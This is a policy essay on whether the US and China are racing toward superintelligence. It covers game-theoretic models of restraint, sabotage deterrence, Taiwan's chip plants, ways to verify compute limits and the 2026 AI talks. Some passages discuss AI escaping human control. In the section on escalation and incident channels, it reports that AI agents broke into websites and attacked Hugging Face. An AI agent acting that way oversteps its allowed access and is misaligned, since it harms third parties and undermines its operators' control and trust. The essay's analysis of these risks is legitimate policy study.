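China's official plans mostly set targets for using AI. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its AI Plus plan of August 2025 set adoption targets for smart devices and AI agents of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Neither plan sets a date for building a system that outdoes people at everything. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leaders, to steer AI towards practical applications and to make China self-reliant in advanced chips and basic software. He also asked for systems to warn of AI's risks.

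People who think Beijing is racing often cite a Politburo statement from April 2023, which called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators translate this as "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". It could mean OpenAI's stated goal or large models like ChatGPT, which was then five months old.

Chinese laboratories are more direct about pursuing AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described it as the company's goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and superintelligence the final aim. But in February 2025 Alibaba planned to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, an amount that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together now spend in less than four weeks.

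Analysts disagree about how focused China is on AGI. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, have argued for years that China is serious about AGI and is pursuing it partly through brain-inspired research and robots. They say Americans who watch only language models will miss this work. Zhu Songchun, one of China's best-known AI researchers, urged the government in 2023 to give AGI the priority it once gave to nuclear weapons, missiles and satellites. By contrast, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Selina Xu wrote in the *New York Times* in August 2025 that Silicon Valley was fixated on AGI while China was busy putting existing AI to use.

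China's plans and spending better fit the second reading, that Beijing prefers wide use of AI to a race. China's leading AI companies still compete with one another, and the state has not visibly pooled their chips. But a preference for wide use also suits a country with many factories and few good chips, so Beijing's aims could change as its chip supply grows. They could also change if Washington announced a race, so the fact that China is not racing now is weak evidence of what it would do a month after an American project began.

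### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the premises behind the usual case for racing to superintelligence also count against it. The case requires that superintelligence give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally, putting their own survival first. A country could safely come second if the advantage were not decisive, and rival governments would have no reason to race if they didn't understand the stakes.

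Superintelligence would give the United States military dominance only if it met two demanding conditions. It would have to bring a sudden jump in military power, because rivals could match or disrupt a gradual improvement. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still destroy several American cities can resist American coercion, however good American AI may be.

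If both premises hold, the rival has a strong reason to attack before the project succeeds. It might use hackers or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories, hoping that a limited attack would lead only to a limited war. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. They see three ways a leader could avoid this danger:

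- The rival doesn't grasp what superintelligence would mean. But then it isn't racing, and the leader has no need to race either.
- The leader hides the project. This is unlikely to work, because a rival can monitor construction, power use, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
- The rival thinks it may win. This requires a very close race, with no time to spare for safety.

Better security could stop China from keeping pace by stealing the project's results, but stopping the theft would give China more reason to attack.

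If the military premise is right, losing control of AI also becomes more likely and more serious. AI would have to improve extremely fast to outpace every rival military and AI, and methods that control today's systems might fail on much more capable ones. A system strong enough to defeat a superpower would also threaten its owner's survival if it escaped control. Even if the system obeyed, the few people who commanded it might use it to dominate their own country.

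The danger of concentrated power probably worries leaders in Beijing less than leaders in Washington. Xi might fear that an AI project would create a rival to the Party, but he would not see concentrated power as a defeat in itself. Fear of war or of losing control would have to be the main restraint on China.

### Two tables

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. Many supporters of racing treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The table shows a country's payoff for each combination of choices, and the two games differ in only one payoff.

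| Own choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in a trust dilemma | 3 | 1 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 4p on average. In the trust dilemma, racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), so restraint is the better choice if

4p > 2p + 1

which means that p must exceed 1/2. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1. This is always one more than restraint, so no amount of trust is enough.

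Katzke and Futerman's own illustrative payoffs are more favourable to restraint. A country gets 10 if both countries show restraint, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. (Their table fits their text only if each pair of payoffs lists the second player first.) If p is the probability that the rival shows restraint, restraint is better when 10p > p + 1. A country therefore needs to be only about 11 per cent confident that its rival will show restraint, which is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

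Which table is right depends on how much winning is worth and how likely racing is to end in disaster. Suppose a country that races alone gets 6 if it succeeds and 0 if the attempt leads to war, loss of control or some other disaster. If the probability of disaster is r, racing alone is worth 6(1 − r), which is 5 if r is one sixth, 4 if r is one third and 3 if r is one half. Joint restraint is worth 4, so racing alone is better only if r is below one third. Two governments with the same values could therefore face different games if one thinks its own AI is more likely to cause disaster.

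The payoffs are based on defensive realism, the theory that states mainly want to survive. Other realists, such as John Mearsheimer, hold that great powers try to dominate because dominance is the best protection. A leader who holds this view might value victory at 10 instead of 6, which would make racing alone better than restraint unless the probability of disaster exceeded 60 per cent. President Trump repeated after his November meeting with Xi that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). He may not have meant this as strategic doctrine, but it would be rash for Chinese planners to assume he didn't.

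Fear of a rival can also be enough to make a country race. In an example from the paper, the United States thinks building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as the catastrophe. It therefore races, even though it ranks human extinction last. For the United States to hold back, an agreement would have to lower its estimate of the chance that China will build superintelligence to below 10 per cent.

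An agreement requires both countries to be reluctant to race. If Washington believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma, it will race, and if Beijing understands this, it will race too, even if it would have preferred restraint.

Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is easier to sustain if the players meet again. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability d, and one betrayal leads to racing in every later round. Restraint is then worth 4 / (1 − d) over time and cheating is worth 5 + d / (1 − d), so restraint is at least as good if d is 1/4 or more. But the prize is so large because it is assumed to be a decisive advantage, which would end the game at once and remove the threat of later punishment.

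The argument is weakest when its premises are only possibly true. A government that sees a 20 per cent chance that superintelligence would be decisive, and otherwise expects ordinary commercial competition, would keep building larger data centres without ever deciding to race. Today the same companies use the same chips for civilian AI and for pursuing superintelligence, and the models they sell are steps towards what they hope will be superintelligence. This makes a superintelligence project harder to distinguish from civilian AI than Katzke and Futerman think.

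### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, accepts much of the same reasoning but does not rely on trust. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI at the time, is now Meta's chief AI officer. The three reject a Manhattan Project because they don't believe China would stand by while the United States built one. A huge guarded computing site would be visible from space and vulnerable to attack. China would have reason to stop the project whether or not it expected the Americans to keep control of the resulting AI.

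Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the great powers already deter one another from bidding for AI dominance through the threat of sabotage, and call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state that sees a rival bidding for dominance can start with spying, then quietly corrupt a training run or damage equipment. If that fails, it can launch open cyberattacks on power supplies or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. A state that expects this has little reason to make the bid. To keep the threat stable, they want governments to make the steps of escalation clear, build data centres away from cities and allow some inspection. They also want tighter control of AI chips and more American chip factories, in case Taiwan's stop working.

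The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which retaliation follows an unmistakable nuclear attack. Sabotage, however, has to happen before the rival succeeds, so the state planning it has to judge how close the rival is. In a RAND commentary the same month, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubted that such a threat would be nearly as dependable as nuclear deterrence.

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses its criticism on detection. Spies can count chips and power lines but may miss an improvement in methods that makes a modest data centre dangerous. They may also mistake a commercial expansion for a bid for dominance, which could lead to a needless attack. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence does not need perfect detection, since spies inside a company can learn much and the mere possibility of an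 attack can make a government cautious.

Sabotage would also have to do a lot of damage. If American effective compute grows 15-fold a year, destroying a share x of it sets the country back by

ln(1 / (1 − x)) / ln(15) years

Destroying half of America's AI computing capacity would set its developers back about three months, and destroying three-quarters would set them back about six, which is close to the present American lead. Corrupting a training run would cause a much shorter delay, because developers save copies during training and can restart from the last good one. To gain much time, an attacker would have to hit many sites belonging to several companies, which would look like war. A national project that moved everything to one place would make the attacker's task easier, which supports the case against building one.

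Governments would also need to know where the red line is. David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that it must be early enough to leave time to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI that takes over the work of improving AI. But this is happening gradually, and Dario Amodei says AI systems already help build their successors. China has not attacked anyone over this, either because it does not see it as a red line, because it cannot enforce one, or because it is waiting for something more obvious.

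Escalation is the most serious objection because AI agents can now accidentally cause incidents that look like attacks. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents broke into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The article quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who says it is unclear how one government would convince the other that a break-in by agents into sensitive Chinese or American systems was not deliberate. Two countries that expected sabotage from each other would be especially likely to assume that it was.

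### Taiwan and a self-sufficient China

The danger depends partly on Taiwan, where TSMC makes the best AI chips. Some strategists think the island's factories protect it, because a war would destroy something everyone needs. In *Broken Nest* (2021), Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded, so that China would lose its supply of chips and be unable to use the plants itself.

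This threat weakens as China learns to supply itself. American controls have already cut Huawei off from TSMC, so China has less to lose there than it did in 2019. If Huawei could meet China's needs from SMIC and CXMT, destroying TSMC's plants would hurt the United States much more than China, because Nvidia's output would collapse while Huawei's continued. A government that expected superintelligence to be decisive might see this as a reason to act.

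The opposite view is that China would be less desperate if it had its own chips, because an embargo would no longer threaten its future in AI and Taiwan's factories would no longer be worth seizing. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that trade keeps the peace only while countries expect it to continue. A country that depends on imports and expects to lose them may fight while it still can. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States until Washington cut it off in the summer of 1941. It attacked that December, as its stocks were running down.

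The payoff table can express both readings. If R is the payoff from joint restraint, T from racing alone, P from joint racing and S from being left behind, a country needs trust of at least

p = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

With the trust-dilemma numbers, China would hold back only if it thought the chance of US restraint was at least 1/2. Domestic chips would make a joint race less bad for China. If its payoff from that race (P) rises from 1 to 2, the chance it needs rises to 2/3. But domestic chips might also make being left behind less bad, since China could catch up later. If only its payoff from being left behind (S) rises, from 0 to 0.5, the chance it needs falls to 1/3. This second effect disappears if superintelligence is decisive, because China could not catch up later. So the people who most fear superintelligence have the most reason to expect Chinese self-sufficiency to make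 restraint harder.

Chips would be only one consideration in any decision about Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war there would cut China's GDP by about 17 per cent in the first year and America's by about 7 per cent. Lost trade and sanctions would harm China even if it made every chip it used. Beijing's claim to the island is also much older than the AI industry. When Xi raised Taiwan in Shenzhen, Trump answered that the United States does not support its independence, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

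China is unlikely to be fully self-sufficient before 2030. Until then, it will be able to keep essential AI services running without Taiwan but will still be far enough behind to fear the American lead. This may be the most awkward stage, because an embargo would no longer stop China but could still make it feel cornered.

### Counting chips that China makes itself

An agreement to limit AI would be easier to verify if every important chip came from Nvidia. Washington could ask the company how many it had sold, threaten to cut off supplies to a country that cheated, and require checks built into the chips. One such check measures how quickly a chip responds to a signal from a computer in a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of that computer.

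Huawei's chips remove most of these advantages. The United States can't cut off a supply it doesn't control or order Huawei to build American checks into its chips. Beijing also distrusts such checks. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20 chip, and Nvidia denied there were any. An agreement would therefore need chip features that both sides had examined, and inspectors who could follow chips from the factory to the data centre.

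Fairly small errors can undermine factory inspections. If SMIC used 20,000 wafers a month for the Ascend 950, with 140 dies on each, it would print 33.6 million dies a year. If it declared a yield of 35 per cent when the true yield was 40 per cent, it could hide 1.68 million working dies a year, enough for 840,000 chips. Inspectors would do better to count dies after testing, or the stacks of high-bandwidth memory that the best chips need. Memory counts would miss the Ascend 950PR, though, because it uses slower memory.

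Once inspectors have a register of chips, they need to know what the chips do. Yonadav Shavit, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), proposed that each chip occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it is training. Inspectors would pick chips at random and check their fingerprints against the developer's declared training records. If a secret run used a share f of all the registered chips, a random sample of n chips would include at least one of them with probability

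1 − (1 − f)^n

If a run uses 1 per cent of the registered chips, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Sampling takes little effort and works equally well whether a country has a hundred thousand chips or ten million. But it cannot find chips that were never registered, and China already has a large stock of foreign chips, some of them smuggled.

Researchers therefore recommend using several kinds of checks at once. Baker, Kulp and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), describe six largely independent layers. One relies on security features built into chips, and two rely on monitoring devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, such as legally protected whistleblowers. Some of the technical layers still need substantial development.

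Inspections also reveal secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance often reveals enough to threaten a country's security. An American inspector at SMIC would learn which foreign machines the factory depends on most, and Washington could use that information to tighten its export controls. A Chinese inspector in an American data centre would learn where to sabotage it. An agreement on AI would probably need separate promises about export controls and sabotage.

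### How well could inspectors find hidden sites?

Whether an agreement could hold depends heavily on the size of training run it tries to ban. A draft treaty that MIRI published in 2025 would prohibit runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of any cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s. The table shows what a secret 100-day run would need at several limits, assuming H100s that run at 40 per cent of full speed and use 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling.

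| Size of secret run | H100s needed | Power | Comparable user of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 290 | 0.4 megawatts | An office building |
| 10^26 operations | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | A paper mill |
| 10^27 operations | 290,000 | 400 megawatts | An aluminium smelter |

Satellites can find a 400-megawatt data centre from its cooling equipment and power lines, though a government could disguise one beside other heavy industry. They would almost certainly miss 290 chips in an office block. A strict treaty would therefore depend on controlling every chip, while a looser treaty could rely more on satellites. The looser treaty would also soon be out of date. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^26 operations in 2028 would achieve as much as one nine times as large in 2026. Katzke and Futerman accept that better algorithms, or training spread across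 many distant sites, would make control harder.

If inspectors undercounted Huawei's 2026 output by 10 per cent, they would miss the equivalent of 88,000 H100s. Those chips could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, around 15 times the compute used to train GPT-4. They would need roughly 120 megawatts, about one ten-thousandth of China's electricity use. In Epoch AI's generous scenario for 2030, the same error would miss 1.2 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents.

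Past nuclear programmes give some idea of how long a secret site can stay hidden. An Iranian opposition group exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, about two years after construction began. Western leaders revealed a second plant, at Fordow, in 2009, after about three years of work. Syria had been building a reactor for several years when Israel identified it in 2007. Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear site without discovering the country's large secret enrichment programme. Intelligence agencies knew of some sites before the public did, but taking two or three years to detect a site would be far too long for AI, where the lead is a matter of months.

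A simple calculation shows why speed matters so much. Suppose a country has four independent ways to find a hidden project, such as satellites, power records, defectors and financial records, and each has a 30 per cent chance of success in a year. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.7^4 ≈ 76 per cent

in a year, but only 51 per cent in six months. Now suppose Washington begins with 30 per cent confidence that Beijing is complying. By Bayes' rule, a year of searching that finds nothing should raise its confidence to about 64 per cent, while six months should raise it to only 47 per cent. In the trust dilemma with a threshold of 1/2, the longer search is enough and the shorter one just falls short. With Katzke and Futerman's threshold of 11 per cent, Washington would not have needed the search. These are invented detection rates, but they show that how much inspection an agreement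 needs depends on how much both governments fear a race.

A leading country can also tolerate slower detection, as long as it learns of cheating before the cheater catches up. A larger American lead would therefore make an agreement safer for Washington. It would not reassure Beijing, which would start further behind if the Americans cheated. However, American journalists and employees would be more likely than Chinese ones to expose a secret project.

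### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The actual talks have been about much smaller things. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence". American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, but this time more senior officials led the talks. 聯合新聞網 reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired the September session and that the next was due on 27 November.

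Trump made clear that the dialogue would not slow American AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and was ahead by at least a year. The measured lead is closer to four to eight months. Overconfidence could make him careless about Chinese competition, but Kyle Chan told The Straits Times that it also gives him more freedom to allow talks. Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

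Both sides went into the November meeting with practical aims. Bessent wanted to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported more specific Chinese goals in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The governments would first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens to a country that doesn't report. The article also calls for other countries to have more say.

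An incident channel is worth having even if the two sides barely trust each other, because a government whose AI agents have escaped usually gains by warning the other side before it decides it is under attack. But the channel will help only if the two sides agree on what counts as an incident and staff it with people who know what has happened. In July OpenAI took days to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, so Washington could not have warned anyone at the start.

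Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington restricted remote access to advanced chips. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, and that this would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. According to the Chinese report, Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control.

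Trump and Xi's understanding that humans should control military AI appears in no written statement from their talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing. The new promise covers more kinds of military action but is less formal. It also places no limit on how capable either country's AI may become, so it would not stop a race to superintelligence.

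The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough when the two leaders met in Shenzhen, though both sides promised more cooperation on AI. China's commerce ministry was threatening countermeasures against the new chip rules. The trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* said Trump has less room to keep his promises now that Democrats have won Congress. He and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in December.

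China's nuclear policy suggests what it might accept in an AI agreement. Beijing had long resisted arms control talks because its arsenal is much smaller than America's or Russia's. *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* (Tang, 2026) reports that in Shenzhen it agreed to a dialogue with both countries on reducing nuclear risks. The Pentagon expects China's arsenal to grow from just over 600 warheads in 2024 to more than 1,000 by 2030. China is thus willing to talk about avoiding accidents while it catches up, but it has not accepted limits that would keep it behind. Capping each country's total number of AI chips at present levels would raise the same objection. Beijing could more easily accept a common limit on the largest training runs, because it would bind the United States first.
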